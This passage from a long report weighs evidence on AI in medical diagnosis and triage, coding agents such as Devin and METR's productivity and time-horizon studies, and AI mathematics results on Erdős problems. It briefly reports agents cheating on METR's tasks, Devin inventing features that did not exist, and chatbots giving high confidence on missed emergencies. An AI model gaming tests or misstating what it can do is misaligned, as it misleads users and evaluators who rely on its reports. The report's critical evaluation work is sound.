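That last figure comes from only three runs on the six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over the doctors working without it ran from 2 points to 30. Goh and colleagues had refined the prompt for those runs, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot once or never. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4 because it can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations for the gap, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions.

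Several teams have since tried to make doctors and AI work better together. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial, run in response to Goh's result, of a customised GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) explains that the trial tested two arrangements, one in which the AI gave the first opinion and one in which it gave the second. Both arrangements helped. Bentegeac and colleagues ran a trial with GPT-5 and 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 doctors, of whom 76 finished, to diagnose rare diseases with either an internet search alone or a search and RaDaR.

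| Randomised trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR | 28% | 49% | not reported for these cases |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. In the kidney trial, for instance, an answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the doctor's top three. The comparison group in that trial had no reference material, which probably made the model's benefit look larger. In all three trials that tested the model alone, it scored higher than the doctors who were using it.

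In the kidney trial, each doctor in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. When the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Incorrect suggestions did very little harm, turning just one of 69 correct answers wrong. The doctors in this trial would have gained more of the model's advantage if they had been less cautious about its advice.

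Only 25% of their first answers were correct, compared with 37% in the group without AI. This could be chance, or the doctors may have taken less care because they knew they would get help, as radiologists may have done in the Plano mammography study. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the rise from 25% to 58% within one group.

Other trials suggest that doctors can trust AI too much. In the rare-disease trial, doctors in the RaDaR group were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the group with only a search engine. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall, but about a third of its answers were wrong and given with high confidence, compared with about a fifth in the other group.

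Chanda and colleagues found that sources which seem to support a wrong answer can lead doctors to trust it. They showed 46 doctors answers about skin disease from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, together with the sources it cited. The study compared the doctors' accuracy before and after they saw the system's answers, without randomisation. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the doctor had been right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources seemed irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 if a source seemed to support the wrong answer.

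People with less expertise seem to gain the most, as McNamara and colleagues found with Watson for Oncology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. Training may matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71% with a model and 43% without.

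*AI Consilium* reports that reviews published in 2026 found that doctors who used language models benefited on average, but that results varied widely between studies and there was a substantial risk of selective reporting by journals.

### Tests in Kenyan clinics

Written cases leave out most of a doctor's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a model during real visits. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. As they typed their notes, a tool called AI Consult sent the text to GPT-4o and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that they had to read before continuing but could then ignore.

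*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had given to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

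OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32%, which could reflect better notes or better care. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

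In the first month, clinicians who could see the red signals left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose signals Penda had hidden. To get clinicians to act on the warnings, Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers, after which the benefit grew.

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a randomised trial of almost the same tool in the same clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients. This time the main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician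 had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate reversed direction, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group. But the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. A tool that prevents one diagnostic error in 18 visits would be unlikely to halve that rate, because most people with a cough or a rash recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

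The notes were better again, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that GPT-4o cost. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, and found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the warnings and partly followed another 57%. Unlike those in the earlier study, they received no extra encouragement to use the tool, so the results may show what a clinic can expect from installing the software alone.

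Agweyu and colleagues say that newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. That seems likely, but a more accurate warning won't help a patient if the clinician dismisses it.

### Patients asking for themselves

Alex's mother consulted ChatGPT without a doctor present. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied people in that situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what sort of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

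When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without a chatbot.

Participants often left out symptoms that were in the description they were given, perhaps because they did not realise these mattered. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations. But they usually listed it among other suggestions, and participants often failed to pick it out.

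Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 70% of users give the chatbot the details it needs, that it then names the right condition 90% of the time, and that 60% of users accept the answer. Only 38% of users would end up with the right condition (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.60). Perfect diagnosis would raise that to 42%, while getting the necessary details from 95% of users would raise it to 51%, even with no improvement in diagnosis.

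The participants were acting out an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. Courtney did, but she had three years of observations and a set of MRI notes, and was determined enough to type them all in. Her case is therefore weak evidence of what an average user would get from the same chatbot.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had failed to recommend going to hospital in 52% of test emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers.

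The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 answers, all to variations of cases involving two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. Pooling the two sets would give a failure rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

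The study did find a real weakness. ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs in the asthma case but then discounted them, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Its responses to suicidal users were also erratic. When an invented patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the program displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results.

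Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that Ramaswamy's test had produced part of the failure rate. Its prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters without asking questions. Fraile Navarro's team did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they ran the basic version of each description through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' answers to the emergency cases were not urgent enough.

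When the models could answer in their own words, the failure rate rose to 50%. All of those errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", though a patient whose breathing is getting worse may not be safe waiting for an appointment later in the day. An earlier experiment with a different asthma case found the opposite effect. Three models chose emergency care in at most a quarter of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in free text. The failure rate so depends heavily on the format, and Digital Health's headline warrants as much caution as a success story.

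Other tests of recent models have found fewer missed emergencies, but still too many for anyone to rely on a chatbot alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about lung and breathing problems. In high-risk cases, the advice was not urgent enough in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in every one, but they did so in 96% of all their answers, so the rating would not have warned anybody.

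All of these studies tested the model alone, using descriptions clearer than most patients would write. Evidence about what people do with the advice is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that research on symptom chatbots relies mostly on what people say they would do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, none of which involved a language model. Even *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, used the length and smoothness of the consultation as its main measures, rather than the patients' health.

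### Whether newer models ask better questions

Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that the Oxford participants used models from 2024, and that a good doctor does not expect patients to know which symptoms matter. If newer models prompt users for the missing details, much of the gap could disappear even if users behave the same way.

There is some evidence that chatbots ask for missing information. In 60% of the free-text answers about emergencies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, the chatbot told the patient to check or report something and made its advice depend on the result. A test that allows only one message cannot give credit for this, because the patient never replies. MAI-DxO also did well largely by asking questions. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this directly and reached the diagnosis with $795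 of tests, while o3 alone ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong.

Models sometimes give advice before asking questions, though. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes four conversations with each of three models, from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, none of the first replies did this, and all of them contained at least three questions about urgency. The models could already produce the right questions, so a company could achieve much of this improvement by changing its instructions. However, the sample is tiny and the patients followed a script.

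*MedClarify* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which lists the candidate diagnoses and then chooses the follow-up questions that would best distinguish between them. The method still depends on the answers. Microsoft's gatekeeper replied to every question accurately and in clinical language, which frightened parents cannot be expected to do. Courtney thought Alex's refusal to sit cross-legged was an important clue and included it in what she typed. A trial of newer models should measure how often they get a detail like that from a parent who has not thought to mention it.

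## Coding agents: launch videos, user impressions and measured work, 2024 to 2026

Programmers can check an AI system's work more easily than patients can, because they can run the code to see whether it works. But claims about coding tools have still gone beyond the evidence, both in companies' launch videos and in users' reports of time saved.

### The launch of Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. Devin was a coding agent, a language model with its own computer on which it could write files, run programs and look things up on the web. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented it in a series of videos. In one, Devin read a blog post and then got an image-generating program running to hide messages in pictures. In others, it built and published a small website, and set up the training of a language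 model when given only a link. Another video concerned Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers, and Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs there and "it could do those too". In an announcement quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, Cognition also said that Devin had passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies.

The videos showed that Devin could complete certain tasks at least once, but Wu's post also included a success rate. In Cognition's test on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, Devin solved 13.86% of the problems. The previous best system had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when it was told which files to edit. This was a big advance, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. One of the videos showed it fixing a SWE-bench problem, a fault in how an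 algebra program handled logarithms. Viewers saw a success from a test that Devin mostly failed, though the post gave the success rate at the end.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, an experienced developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared Devin's Upwork video with the job the customer had advertised. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, Brown found that Devin had not done that job, and that it had made errors in its own code and then fixed them. The person who had posted the job soon released a video supporting Brown. Programmers routinely fix their own mistakes, but a viewer could easily have mistaken these fixes for progress on the customer's problem.

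If Brown was right, the video did not even show that Devin had completed that job. To notice this, someone had to read the job advertisement, and knowing how many other jobs Devin had attempted would not have helped.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe how it handled 20 tasks from their team's own work at Answer.AI, a research company. They had seen plenty of enthusiasm online but few detailed accounts from users.

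Devin's first two tasks went very well. It moved data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human help, and guided the user through the necessary account settings. Whitaker then used only a phone to have it build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. If the team had stopped there, they could have honestly published a 100% success rate, but only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded.

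| Type of task | Successes | Unclear | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Three successes in 20 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Counting the third as a success was generous, because some of the sample code was wrong in what was a task to research how to build a chat program.

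Failed tasks could take more time than the successful ones saved. Devin spent over a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting company did not support, and made up features that did not exist. The team classed this result as unclear because the task was impossible. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. The team could find no pattern in which tasks would work. A tool that succeeds 15% of the time can still be useful if its users know which tasks it can do, but this team had to try each task to find out.

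The team chose the tasks, which were probably harder than average for Devin. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two less common programming tools that would be relatively rare in a language model's training data. But the team was not hostile to AI, and preferred Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs an AI step by step.

A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI reports spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed one and partly completed another. Across the two trials, Devin fully completed four of 30 tasks, or 13%, almost exactly Cognition's benchmark figure from March. The match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and Cognition had been changing the product. Still, that figure, the only number in the launch post, was a far better guide to customers' results than any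 of the videos.

TweakTown also exaggerated the failures. Its headline put Devin's failure rate at 85%, which counts the three unclear results as failures, while the team's own figure was 70%.

### What developers believed about their own speed

A programmer who says "this tool saves me hours every week" is guessing how long the work would have taken without the tool, because programmers normally do each task only once, either with AI or without it. The claim still seems better evidence than a launch video, since nobody selected the programmer's best moment and the programmer has seen the failures too.

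METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured how accurate these guesses are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

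Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as faults to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each task at random to one condition or the other. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025. The tasks took two hours on average. The researchers' measure was the percentage change in time:

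change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

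The developers also recorded how long they spent on each task. The average times for the two conditions showed that they were slower, contrary to their general impression, but they didn't have that comparison.

The sample of 16 developers was small, and the 95% interval for the change in completion time, from 2% longer to 39% longer, only narrowly excludes no change. The evidence against the developers' belief that they had saved 20% is much stronger, because a saving of that size lies far outside the interval.

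AI also had little opportunity to help in this setting. After five years on a project, a developer often knows where a fault is before opening the file, while the model has to search for it. These projects also have strict standards, so working code may still need a lot of revision. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. They said the result did not mean that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help in the same projects.

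Earlier studies had found large gains, but they used easier tasks or less reliable measures of output. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but the task was to build a very basic web server, which resembles many examples in a model's training data. Others counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting changes into smaller ones, without anyone getting more done. The METR trial avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment.

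### Why the follow-up was hard to run

The tools improved quickly, and in August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

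METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One developer said they avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made such reluctance more common.

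Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, so the whole list takes 76 hours instead of 100, a saving of 24%. If the developer submits only the seven unaffected tasks, the trial will find no saving.

But the refusals don't prove a large speed-up. Developers in the first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was not, and people may prefer a tool because it makes work less tiring. One developer compared going back to working by hand with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks developers had probably become faster by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Time spent was also hard to measure because some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited.

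Studies can avoid the problem of participants refusing to work without AI by letting everyone use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, but it cannot show how either compares with working without AI.

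### How long a task an agent can finish

METR also tests agents working by themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the agent works.

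METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or an expert's estimate where no reliable times exist. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. It can be written as

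P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b).

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that b is about 0.8, a slope at which the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Still, it shows why someone who reads that an agent "can do two-hour tasks" should ask how often it succeeds.

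GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An even chance across tasks therefore doesn't mean an even chance on each task. Repeated attempts, which pass@k allows, would help only with the inconsistent ones.

The people who set the task lengths had never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. This helps to reconcile the time horizons with the slowdown in METR's first trial. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, close to the average length of the tasks in that trial. But the developers in the trial were experts on their own projects, and a task that took one of them two hours might have taken a newcomer much longer.

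### The newest figures

The 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, then grew faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction much too conservative. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

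On 20 November METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon of August 2025.

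The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. For instance, METR uses the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for those who failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The logistic curve doesn't capture this, which is another reason to distrust the half-minute figure for GPT-5.

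Agents do worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside companies are also more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed in 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

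Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the benchmark trend badly misleads people about real work. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The ratio probably exaggerates a real gap, because the 26.7 hours comes from converting a general index of benchmark scores into a horizon, not from METR's own tests. As Naam acknowledges, some of the tasks that researchers give their agents may also be impossible. If one task in five were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would never complete more than 80% of them.

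OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its staff were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that many felt research was speeding up. METR's first trial is a good reason to give that feeling little weight, and staff can write more code and run more experiments without producing correspondingly more useful results.

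### Judging the early demonstrations

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, if the task is well defined and someone can check the result. Much of what Cognition seemed to promise in its 2024 videos has come true.

Later models do not make the videos better evidence about the product Cognition was selling. A company that subscribed in December 2024 expecting a software engineer got an agent that completed roughly one task in seven and sometimes wasted a day on an impossible one. Husain and colleagues were right to go back to tools they could steer.

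The launch was a fairly good sign of where the technology was going, and anyone who took the 14 failures at Answer.AI as proof that agents would never work was proved wrong within two years. But a video of one success is weak evidence about direction too. Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* had also looked promising, and IBM's cancer product had little success. The benchmark result in Wu's post was better evidence, because it showed a sevenfold improvement over the previous best system on a random sample of problems that Cognition had not written.

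## Mathematics and cryptography: single results that can be checked, 2025 to 2026

Mathematicians can often check an answer more thoroughly than programmers can test code, because a valid proof covers every case and a software test covers only the cases someone thought to try. A single success can therefore settle a mathematical question, whatever the system's success rate. But people can still use a correct answer to support false claims about what the system did.

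### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" there. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades.

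Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The site had listed them as "open", which means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to the AI critic Gary Marcus. Weil deleted the post.

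As with Watson, the story grew as people passed it on. Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate, and Weil's "previously unsolved" was not.

GPT-5's actual achievement, finding existing solutions, was useful. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems for which GPT-5 found a published solution, and ten more for which it found notable partial progress in existing papers. Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, which left many to check for forgotten solutions.

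Checking the proofs would not have exposed Weil's mistake, because the published solutions did solve the problems and his error was about who had found them. The same difficulty arose again in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems and another AI system translated them into a form that a computer could check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

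### Problems tried, answers offered and answers right

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account of its own attempt in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open to Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, checks them and revises them. Mathematicians then examined the answers. The counts below come from *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* and *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

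| Google DeepMind's Erdős study | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers offered | 212 | 30% |
| Answers the experts could judge | 200 | 29% |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 | 9% |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 or 5 | 0.6% or 0.7% |

Of the 200 answers that the experts could judge, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were valid only under a reading that the problem's author had not intended, which can happen when loose wording allows an easy solution. The remaining 13 solved the intended problem, but eight of these problems already had solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* counts the other five as apparently new, while *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* count four.

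If Google DeepMind had published only those four or five proofs, its account would have been true, but readers would not have known that mathematicians had judged 40 or 50 answers for each new proof. Aletheia gave no answer to the other 488 problems, which saved the mathematicians some work. A laboratory without experts available to check the remaining answers would have had little use for them, because two-thirds were wrong.

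These rates depend heavily on which problems the researchers try. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier project that started from 2,649 open conjectures in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The researchers used Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automatic proof. Their system resolved 44 of these, or 8.8%. If it could not have solved any of the others, its rate on the full collection would have been 1.7%. Many such conjectures are probably open because few people have tried them. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of those in the *OEIS Open* test, and 47% are about sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses the selection problem by testing models on a random sample of conjectures made by human mathematicians.

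*First Proof* (2026), published in February, posed ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research and that they had solved but never posted online, so a model could not find the answers in an old paper. The organisers published the questions with encrypted answers, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released the solutions. They set no rules about human help and did not grade submissions, so the experiment produced no score, and anyone who announced a success that week had chosen which attempts to announce.

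The organisers were stricter with their next ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that they tested four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic teams' programs, which call publicly available models. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. That paper used the refereed proofs to test an automatic checker but, on the organisers' advice, excluded every proof from one of the four systems because each contained so many errors.

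Ten problems are enough to tell a good system from a hopeless one, but too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system solved five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on similar problems would be about 19% to 81%.

### How a check can replace a success rate

A success rate tells a reader how far to trust an answer that nobody has checked. Once someone has checked it, the quality of the check matters more. Suppose a system produces R right answers and W wrong ones, and the check passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right is

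R / (R + fW)

In Google DeepMind's study, 13 answers were right (R) and 187 were wrong (W), counting valid answers to the wrong question as wrong. If careless reviewers had passed all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, about nine wrong answers would have got through, and two in five of the problems reported as solved would not have been. If the check passed only one wrong answer in a million, nearly every answer that passed would be right even if the system had produced 100,000 wrong ones, so the reader would not need to know how many attempts had failed.

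Computer-checked proofs come close to this. In the proof language Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Epoch AI says that "an accepted proof is a proof" and requires Lean proofs in its benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*.

The remaining weakness is the translation of the question into Lean. If the translator leaves out a condition, the computer may correctly accept a proof of a trivial statement. *OEIS Open* warns that mistranslated conjectures are likely to be easier to resolve, so they may be overrepresented among the successes. In the earlier project, people reviewed all 44 resolved conjectures and found no such mistakes. A mathematician still has to read the Lean statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

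### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

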